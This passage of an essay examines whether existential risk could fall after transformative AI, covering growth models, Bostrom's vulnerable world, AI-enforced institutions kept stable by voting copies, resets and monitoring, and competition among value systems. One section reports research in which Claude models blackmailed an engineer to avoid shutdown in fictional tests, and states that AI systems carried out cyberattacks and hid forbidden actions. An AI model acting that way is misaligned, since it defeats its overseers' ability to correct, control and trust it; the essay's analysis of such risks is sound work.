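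Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, replied that the drop doesn't have to be certain. If there is an even chance that risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, and otherwise it stays at 20%, the 160 in the table becomes about 80, which is still a lot. Shulman thinks Thorstad's argument works only for someone more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach a lasting safe state. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" and asks for an extended argument that the claim deserves such a probability.

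Thorstad's demand seems fair, because the average risk can fall without any mechanism making the world safer. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where the risk is always 20% per century and one where it is always 0.01%. The average risk in the first century is 10%. For people still alive after 20 centuries, it is about 0.24%, because only about 1% of the dangerous worlds last that long. The survivors should feel safer, even though the risk in each kind of world hasn't changed. Similarly, a long quiet period after transformative AI could make people more confident even if nothing had made the world more stable.

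### Shulman's list

Shulman thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and gives several reasons:

- Wealth and technology would protect people against natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would protect them against engineered diseases.
- Advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter.
- Local production would shorten supply chains, so that industry could regrow after a disruption.
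- Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth.

Shulman also expects aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people want) to block dangerous AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. That depends on whether AI-run institutions can last.

Protection against natural disasters would hardly matter, since by Ord's estimates removing all natural risk would cut total existential risk by only about 0.06%. Protection against disease is more promising because it addresses one of the two dangers that worry Ord most, and because a barrier or steriliser can work against a pathogen nobody has identified yet. This protection would last only if defence stayed cheaper than attack.

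Thorstad doubts that settling space would help soon enough. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop an AI that could take over the Earth, and anyone able to infect every person on Earth could probably get the pathogen to Mars as well. Distances of many light years might give real protection, but he expects settlement that distant to take many millennia. These objections are weaker for a world that has survived the AI transition, because part of the AI risk would have passed and AI might make settlement much faster. Even a nearby colony could escape a pathogen that leaked from a laboratory by accident, since the journey would serve as a quarantine. But colonies would still be exposed to deliberate attacks, including from each other.

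### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who could still acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow much or how it would reduce risk so sharply.

A world government would care about 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population does, and India and China each have more than 15%. Thorstad infers that uniting such countries could make existential risk at most 20 times as important to the decision-maker. But lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction.

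This comparison probably underrates unity. Two rival states may each build a weapon that neither would want if the other didn't exist, and uniting them could remove the reason for building it. The size of a risk needn't change by the same factor as a government's concern about it. Thorstad's objection to patience is harder to answer, because a democratic government that sacrificed a great deal for people thousands of years in the future would have to keep winning elections among people who care mostly about the present.

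### Richer and therefore safer

The most developed argument for a fall comes from economics. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called an early version of it "probably the best argument" for the hypothesis. The newer version is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which a single planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If technology is at level A and people keep a share x of what they could consume, they consume Ax, and the hazard rate is

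δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology makes the world more dangerous, and giving up consumption makes it safer. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner sacrifices nothing and risk climbs. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their lives and they have more to lose. The planner then buys more and more safety, and risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that first increases and then decreases as countries get richer.

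The fall in risk depends on two assumptions about the constants. The first is that β is greater than α, which means that a society could reduce risk by holding its consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. If that is false, people can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. The second is that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if this holds. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

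Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics, and a present hazard of 0.1% per year. In this example, risk rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. Their planner discounts the future by 2% a year, so it doesn't reduce risk out of special concern for the distant future. The example resembles the self-maintaining basin, in which people make the world safer for ordinary reasons.

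This safety is expensive, however. With the constants in that example, the long-run hazard falls by about a third per century, but the share of output that people consume halves about every 58 years. After 300 years at that rate, safety would take more than 97% of what people could otherwise consume. People would still get richer by about 0.8% a year, because technology would raise output faster than the consumed share shrank. But the world would stay safe only if every generation agreed to give up a larger share of output than the last.

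Thorstad first objected that the early version of the model treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas most of the danger comes from technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard depend directly on technology, which they believe answers this. He also objected that safety research can be dangerous. For instance, a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. In the newer model, this danger is a reason to doubt that β is greater than α.

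His remaining objection is that the fall in risk requires good policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country bears the full burden of its own efforts but gets only part of the benefit, and countries will tend to do too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusions about growth and risk. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the first draft, a critic said that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. The model's biggest departure from the real world is that it has a single planner and no rivals, so it is good evidence that wealth could push risk down but weak evidence that it would.

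### Could AI itself end the danger?

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. He is also sceptical of such predictions in general. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth. This reservation counts against assuming that a world with transformative AI would have such a manager, though not against the arrival of transformative AI, which needn't be superintelligent.

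Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, broke the case for an AI-driven time of perils into 18 premises, five of which concern what happens after people have built aligned AI. The AI must be capable enough to remove the other existential risks, and it must stop any misaligned AI, remain aligned indefinitely, and never serve bad actors. The fifth premise is that no unknown danger arrives that it can't handle. If the five were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold would be 59%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. Bernard notes that such premises are probably correlated, since an AI that could solve other risks would also be better at stopping misaligned AI, so these figures may be too low. But the AI must stay aligned and out of the service of bad actors forever. If its values had even a small constant chance per century of drifting disastrously,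 the hazard rate would never reach zero.

### Running out of inventions

Risk might also fall because no dangerous technologies are left to invent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for having capabilities close to the physical maximum. If the number of possible technologies is finite, a civilisation that survives discovering them all faces no further danger from new ones.

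How much this would help depends on the kind of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish transition risk, which comes from developing new technology, from state risk, which comes from living with existing technology. Suppose 100 dangerous inventions remain, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives. The chance that at least one does is about 39%, and once all 100 have arrived, the transition risk is gone. But suppose there is also a 0.01% chance per century that some group uses the finished set of technologies to cause a catastrophe. That state risk continues, and over 10,000 centuries it adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe.

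In the growth model, risk keeps falling only because society keeps getting richer, so a ceiling on technology would remove the mechanism that lowers risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that permanent stagnation at any level of technology with some state risk makes a catastrophe inevitable. In the December 2025 version of their paper, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. Technological maturity would therefore bring existential security only if defences at the ceiling were nearly perfect or people had some other way of stopping attacks.

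### The urn of inventions

Bostrom doubts that people could count on such defences. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people mostly can't tell a ball's colour before drawing it and can't put it back.

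His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. In reality they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, a few people would have destroyed cities, and no government could have stopped them all. Other black balls might be a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a profitable activity that does great harm once millions of people take it up.

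Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

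Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so a black ball needn't be an existential catastrophe. The urn metaphor is also limited because real inventions change the effects of later ones. A pathogen that would be a black ball today might be a grey one in a city full of cheap detectors. Bostrom favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones where possible.

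He doubts that this or changing people's motives would be enough. If a million people would use an easily made nuclear weapon, persuading 99% of them not to would leave 10,000 who would. The general remedies he considers are therefore extremely effective preventive policing for individuals and small groups, and strong global governance for states that can't restrain themselves alone. In one illustration of the policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious.

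Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now, and he admits that it could do terrible harm. Governments could use the same surveillance to crush dissent, and under a bad world government, nobody would be left outside to oppose it. People could end up in Ord's "world in chains" while trying to avoid extinction. Such tight control might also make the world more fragile.

Bostrom and Shulman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The AI police in Shulman's list would take humanity out of the semi-anarchic default condition, which Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need to leave. They differ mainly in that Shulman expects this to happen and to last. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, keeping risk low after transformative AI would take continued policing, and a lapse could raise it again even after centuries of safety.

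### Weak ciphers in 2026

Late in 2026, AI exposed new vulnerabilities in cryptography, the mathematics people already relied on to protect payments, messages and software updates. OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses and told the US government about them. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the US National Security Agency asked the companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

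Breaking a cipher is not a black ball, because it doesn't kill anyone directly and people can replace the cipher, although replacing it everywhere may take years. We also can't infer from one case how many dangerous discoveries remain. The case does support a narrower point of Bostrom's, that a world can be more vulnerable than anyone living in it realises. The weaknesses were there before AI found them, so the defence had seemed strong partly because people lacked the ability to attack it. A world after transformative AI would have far more of that ability, and many of its safeguards, from secure AI models to treaty monitoring, would presumably depend on cryptography.

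The companies' response was a small, mostly voluntary version of Bostrom's remedies, and it was feasible because few organisations had the findings. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy can only delay others from finding the same weaknesses, and how much it helps depends on how many systems people can repair before then.

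## Which feedbacks could hold a safe world in place?

Shulman's hope that AI will enforce treaties for billions of years depends on institutions lasting far longer than any human institution has. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such institutions will be technically possible once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

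States have fallen for reasons that might not apply to an institution run by AI. Foreign armies conquered some, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders died, and their successors wanted something else. New technologies changed people's values; farming, for example, probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Soldiers and police joined rebellions or stood aside. If AI systems that shared a government's goals did all its essential work, the government would have no disloyal soldiers and wouldn't need heirs. If it also governed the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing, so death may have mattered less than people assume.

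### Storing a goal and sticking to it

An institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction first has to preserve what the ban means. A written text isn't enough, because the founders can't foresee every weapon people might invent. They could instead store a mind, either an AI that had discussed many borderline cases with them or an emulation (a working digital copy) of a human brain. Whenever it was unclear whether the ban covered a new technique, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask.

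Digital error correction can keep that mind intact. The simplest method is to store several copies of the data and overwrite any copy that differs from the majority. The chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. The same method works for calculations if several machines carry out each step and the most common result becomes the input to the next. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as much hardware per step as a million-step one.

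A fire or an earthquake could still destroy every copy in one place, so the institution would spread its copies and everything else it needs to rebuild itself across the Earth and eventually other planets. Suppose each of ten sites has an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and the institution rebuilds any site it loses. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰, which adds up to 1 in 100 million over a trillion years. The main remaining danger is something that strikes every site at once, such as Eubanks's comet or a deliberate worldwide attack.

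An AI's goal could still change even if error correction keeps its files intact. An AI that enforces a ban has to keep learning about new science, and error correction can't prevent changes that result from correctly processing new information. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. AI values might shift too if, like human ones, they are mixed up with everything else the AI has learned.

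Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution can regularly reset its working systems to a version that it has thoroughly tested. If a job requires long experience, fresher copies can supervise the experienced one and block anything catastrophic. Testers can put a copy through simulated crises and inspect its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. (If AI systems have moral status, some of this might be seriously wrong, as the three acknowledge.)

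For an important decision, the institution can start many fresh copies of the original mind and give each one the evidence in a different order. If the verdict depends on the order, something other than the evidence is influencing it. When the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic and keep its systems away from the argument that caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change so that no new dilemmas arise.

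The institution also has to survive disasters and enemies. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines that run on nuclear power could keep running until it clears. The institution could guard against rebels by building more loyal AI systems than there are people. In 2022, chips with about the computing power of a human brain rented for roughly $10 an hour, so having one AI watch one person for a year would have cost about $88,000. If the price fell sixfold per decade, the slow end of the historical range, this would cost about $2,400 a year after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it doesn't control.

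### Eleven copies and one shared fault

Majority votes are their remedy for drift that is effectively random. Suppose 11 copies of an AI vote on whether a new technique falls under the ban. Each copy has independently drifted with a probability of 10%, and a copy that has drifted gives the wrong answer. The majority is wrong if at least six copies are wrong:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k), for k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.0003

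Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. The vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, over 300 times less often than a single copy. With 21 copies, it would be wrong about once in 740,000 votes.

Now add a 1% chance of a fault that all the copies share, such as a gap in their training that makes them misjudge the same kind of weapon. The chance of a wrong verdict becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0103

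The chance of failure is 1.03% with 11 copies and 1.00% with 21, and no number of copies can bring it below 1%. From there, halving the chance of a shared fault would reduce it far more than adding copies.

The long-run risk from shared faults depends on whether they come only from the original design or also from new knowledge. A 1% chance of a fatal flaw in the original design, with no new flaws later, adds only 1% to the total risk. But if each century of new knowledge brings another 1% chance of a fatal shared fault, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's first case, and the institution will almost certainly fail eventually.

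Voting also works only while most of the copies are sound. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of drifting and is never reset. After a century, each copy has a 63% chance of having drifted, and the chance that most of the 11 have drifted is about 82%. A single copy would then be more reliable than the vote. If the institution resets every copy each year, the chance that a majority drifts in the same year at any point in the century is about 1 in 23 million. Yearly resets only work for jobs that a copy can learn in less than a year, which is why Finnveden and colleagues add supervision for other jobs.

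### What is feasible, and what the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, but mostly don't address how likely anyone is to do it. They consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, but are less sure that people could give AI the right goals and keep those goals stable. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up progress entirely. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

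The argument relies mainly on the assumptions that alignment is solved and that a dominant institution has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep it. These assumptions support each other. A dominant institution could ban rival AI, so its own systems wouldn't have to be the cheapest or most capable, and engineers could study them for as long as they liked. The systems would need only human-level ability and values close to the founders'. But the institution would stay dominant only as long as its AI systems were loyal. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world if people fail to solve alignment in time.

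Of the threats to a dominant institution, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A single hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world that it wouldn't cause in a decentralised one. Such a vulnerability would be another shared fault, and the weak ciphers of 2026 show that these faults can go unnoticed for years.

There are some reasons to expect lock-in. Some rulers will want to keep their power, and many groups might agree to ban certain weapons forever. An institution could also become stable gradually, without committing all the resources or choosing all its values at the start. And if society has a fixed chance each year of entering some very stable state, it will eventually enter one.

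We can't tell from that last point whether the state would be good. If the world has a 2% chance per century of settling into a good stable state and a 1% chance of settling into a bad one, it will end up in a good one about two-thirds of the time. Technology that doubled both chances would make the world settle sooner but barely change those odds.

### Treaties, defended stars and escape velocity

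In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument, partly by considering worlds with no dominant institution. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, and that most of this reduction will come from something other than extinction or AI takeover.

One mechanism MacAskill describes is an AI-enforced treaty. Two countries agree on a text, train an AI to understand and enforce it, and design all their military and police AI to obey it. From time to time, they reload the original AI to check that its successors haven't drifted. If a government tried to cheat, its own forces would refuse to help, whereas deterrence would only make it fear retaliation. MacAskill thinks both sides might want such a treaty, perhaps a temporary one, because war and economic conflict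 are wasteful.

Verification is the hard part, because each country has to confirm that the other's AI really has the treaty as its goal. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle with enough progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. But even a perfect understanding of every declared system wouldn't reveal an undeclared one, so the countries would presumably need ordinary inspections as well.

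Defence dominance, in which protecting something takes far fewer resources than attacking it, could preserve a balance of power without any agreement. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage might become permanent once people settle other stars. If nobody can conquer a defended star system, whoever claims it first, or buys it at an auction, can keep it indefinitely. A permanent advantage requires defence to keep taking fewer resources than attack through every later invention, up to technological maturity.

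His third addition is lock-in escape velocity, in which a short period of power could lead to a permanent one. The leaders of a world government could secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on.

Doubling the length of each stage isn't enough to make power permanent, though. Each stage must also make the next one safer. If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each stage, they have a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, and no chance of lasting forever. Their yearly risk of losing power falls roughly in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. But if the chance of losing power also halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

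### Correcting a change or only slowing it

Some of these mechanisms are stabilising feedbacks, because they detect a departure and undo it. Examples are resetting an AI that has drifted, rebuilding a lost site, and stopping someone from making a banned weapon. An AI-enforced treaty is also one if the AI can reverse violations. Voting by itself only keeps a minority of bad copies from affecting the decision, but it becomes part of a stabilising feedback when the institution replaces the outvoted copies.

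Defence dominance only slows change. It makes conquest difficult, so borders tend to stay where they are, but if a sale or a gift moves a border, defence dominance doesn't move it back. In the ball-and-valley picture, the ground is flat and covered in thick mud, so the ball stays wherever it is. Technological maturity and longer lives, which MacAskill also discusses, would stabilise the world by reducing disturbances. They would mean fewer disruptive inventions and fewer successors with new values, but they wouldn't correct any change that still happened.

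Lock-in escape velocity is a reinforcing feedback, since power brings more power. Leaders can use their power to build stabilising feedbacks, such as loyal police, but the growth of that power isn't itself stabilising.

These feedbacks preserve an institution's goal or a division of power, neither of which guarantees a low level of existential risk. Defended borders between star systems might keep a disaster in one from reaching the others, but they wouldn't stop anyone from causing a disaster in their own system. An institution could faithfully enforce a ban on nuclear and biological weapons but fail to address another danger because its founders defined its goal too narrowly.

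The scheme partly passes the test of whether anything would correct the maintainer's failure. If one AI drifts, the others notice and reset it, so the maintenance is one of the basin's own feedbacks. But against faults that all the AIs share, this safe world is an actively maintained state. If they all fail in the same way, no outside power is left to replace them, because the institution's dominance depends on having no rivals.

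### A bad order could last just as long

These mechanisms would preserve a bad order as well as a good one. Error correction could preserve a tyrant's wishes as accurately as a democratic constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A later dictatorship might design its citizens to approve of it, and then it would hardly need surveillance. Defence dominance would protect such a regime from any neighbour that wanted to free its people. Treaties are slightly safer in this respect because at least two parties have to agree, but two dictators could agree to keep each other in power.

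MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that society should aim for a state from which it can still reach good futures, without choosing the final destination. In this state, which he calls viatopia, society is heading for one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody knows yet what that future looks like. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

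A viatopia might have very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of possible futures, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. It would also need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill rejects designing a utopia, because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time gives too little guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. A viatopia resembles Anderies and colleagues' pathway resilience, which also judges a society by which futures it can still reach, but a viatopia has to keep many good paths open as well as avoid bad ones.

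It is hard to make a society stable without closing off good changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If voters repeal a safeguard by mistake and restore it after the next election, they face a few years of higher risk. But a vote to abolish elections could be permanent. So a viatopian constitution would presumably protect the ability to change course more strongly than it protected most policies. A few policies, such as a ban on weapons that could end civilisation, would need the same protection because nobody could reverse the results of a mistake.

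In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes using escape velocity for good ends. The country that leads in AI might pause frontier development for one month, then decide whether to extend the pause by another month, and later perhaps by several more. Or a global convention might spend a month writing a temporary constitution that lasts a year. These first steps are much easier to agree on than a pause of several decades, and later decisions could draw on better AI advice.

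Jacob Watts, a commenter on that post, objected that a series of longer and longer constitutions is itself a gradual lock-in. Watts also pointed out that rulers who gain power presumably still want it, whereas people who stop to reflect may change their minds, so it isn't clear why one pause should lead to a longer one. Another commenter worried that people who favour fast AI development would oppose even a one-month pause if they expected it to grow.

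I think Watts's point about motives is the more serious problem, because it implies that a society that pauses to reflect lacks the reinforcing feedback that drives ordinary lock-in. A dictator's success gives the dictator more means to pursue the same aim, whereas this society has to be persuaded to pause again each time, possibly while the harm from waiting grows. Viatopia therefore describes what a safe world should preserve better than it explains what would keep that in place.

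### How far does alignment training reach?

An AI that guards a treaty for a million years will face situations its makers never imagined. Research from 2026 is mixed on whether current training prepares AI for unfamiliar situations even over much shorter periods.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in fictional dilemmas, including one where Claude could blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

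The team then tried training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This cut misbehaviour to around 1%, about as well as their largest set of examples in which the AI itself faced the dilemma, with one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act) and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

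Alignment training can carry over to quite different situations, but a good test score doesn't show that it has. Training directly on dilemmas like the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in some untested scenario, and that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved.

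Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Lindsey says alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a supervisor who reads that reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding by trying to monitor what happens inside the models, as Finnveden and colleagues would want their institution to do.

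The evidence is more encouraging for failures that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude searched for training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't used during the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. According to Anthropic, the experiment excluded any method that harmed a model's general abilities, and Claude wasn't allowed to simply train the model to copy Claude's own alignment.

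This supports the idea that AI could help keep other AI aligned, but a search like this needs a benchmark for the failure, and nobody has one for the ways an AI's values might drift over centuries. Copies of one model also share the gaps in its training, so a vote among them probably won't catch a gap that their tests miss.

The institutions Finnveden and colleagues describe may still be possible, since today's companies train models quickly and under competition, while a dominant institution could spend centuries on alignment. But if its AI behaved reliably only in familiar situations, the institution could stay safe by keeping the world familiar, even if that meant stopping new technology and new philosophy. A viatopia can't do that, because people have to be free to discover that they were wrong and change direction. The less alignment carries over to new situations, the more a lasting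 institution has to choose between staying stable and leaving the future open.

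## Could competition wear a safe world away?

In a society that keeps its future open, many groups with different aims will compete for resources and influence. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could ban its rivals. Without such an institution, the winners might be groups that care only about winning, and competition could slowly wear away everything people value, even without a war or an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts an irreversible loss of that kind as an existential catastrophe.

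Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out this worry in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* Carlsmith uses "goodness" to mean things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty and concern for the weak, as distinct from power. If trading some goodness for more power always makes a group more likely to win, long competition favours the groups that have traded away the most goodness.

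### Human workers and human values

Carlsmith separates whether humans can compete from whether good values can. Human workers can't, because machines will eventually do almost every job better and more cheaply. But a person's values can direct work that someone else does, as when a parent hires a guard to protect their children. AI could likewise do the work while human values directed it, provided people kept their influence over the institutions in charge.

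Good values could still be at a disadvantage. One reason is the alignment tax, the extra time and resources needed to make an AI that reliably pursues what its makers want. If this work takes a year, developers who skip it get ahead. Better engineering could remove this tax, but a second one comes from the values themselves. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one that is willing to, however well its makers have aligned it.

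Competition can also leave everyone worse off. In a race to settle space, each side might spend huge resources to arrive first, though all would prefer to go slower. Arms races between states work the same way. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases, because every side gains from an agreement and better technology should make agreements easier to keep.

The hardest case is an agent that values growth for its own sake, which Carlsmith calls a locust. Locusts that reached a new galaxy might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would accept a deal to slow down, since burning galaxies uses up material for paperclips, but locusts would have no reason to accept because fast growth is all they want. Other groups would have to stop anyone from creating locusts, or stop the locusts from growing.

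### Copying whatever works

The usual reply is that good agents can do whatever their rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and able to copy its strategy. The contest is then symmetrical, so the AI should gain no more influence than any single group, and humans should keep 99% of the total. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group with similar resources has a strategy that gains about as much influence. People can decide later how to use that influence.

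Locusts break this symmetry because a group that wants to use a galaxy can't copy the strategy of burning it. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people might not know how to align AI, in which case "build a very capable AI" is a strategy that only the AI's side can use. Most of the others would matter even after people had solved alignment:

- Humans are fragile. An AI could threaten to release a plague, and people might have no equally frightening threat to make in return.
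- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whether or not they are better.
- Agents who don't mind destroying the world can take risks that others can't. A group with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half.
- People want to enjoy some of their resources now, while an AI might invest everything.

Christiano expects this last difference to give the AI only a one-time advantage. If people set aside a tenth of their 99% for the long-run future and the AI sets aside all of its 1%, the AI has about 9% of the total set aside. Its share stays at 9% only if people keep investing their savings as fully as the AI does. Suppose instead that everyone earns 3% a year, and people spend a third of their earnings while the AI reinvests all of its own. People's resources then grow by 2% a year and the AI's by 3%, so the AI's share of all resources rises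 from 1% to half in about 460 years.

Wei Dai, replying to the essay, pointed out that people make mistakes about their own goals. An AI that defers to their wishes might therefore lose to one that pursues its goal directly, and people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that they wouldn't need to understand it, because they could tell their AI to gain influence they can use later and leave the method to the AI.

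Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. A large majority can also stop the minority instead of copying it. One commenter agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their 99%, but wondered how the world would get there. A world that has come safely through the AI transition may already be in roughly that position, so the assumption is more useful for such a world than for the transition.

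### One percentage point a year

A small, lasting advantage is enough to overturn a very large majority. Suppose a group that cares only about growth starts with one millionth of all resources, and its resources grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, with continuous compounding. If s is its share after t years, then

s/(1 − s) = (1/999,999) × e^(0.01t)

The group holds half of everything when the right-hand side equals 1, which takes ln(999,999)/0.01, or about 1,380 years. It reaches 1% after about 920 years, half about 460 years later, and 99% about 460 years after that, so it would look negligible for the first nine centuries. Starting even smaller wouldn't delay it much, since a group that started with one billionth would reach half after about 2,070 years.

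The group's share, s, grows at a rate of 0.01 × s(1 − s) per year. This rate is zero when s is zero, so a world with no such group is in equilibrium. The equilibrium is unstable, though, because even a tiny share grows.

This result depends on room to grow. If everyone else's resources increase by 2% a year, they will have grown a trillionfold by the time the group catches up. Suppose instead that all available resources have owners once everyone else's holdings have grown a thousandfold, which takes about 345 years. If nobody can seize or sell property after that, the group's share freezes at about 32 millionths. If owners can sell, a group that never spends anything could keep buying from owners who do, unless the law limits how much anyone can own or taxes large savings.

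If defenders have the advantage over attackers, property could be safe even where no law reaches. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that completely unrestrained locusts would destroy only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The same commenter worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, the group's share of resources would hardly matter, and someone would have to police every settled region.

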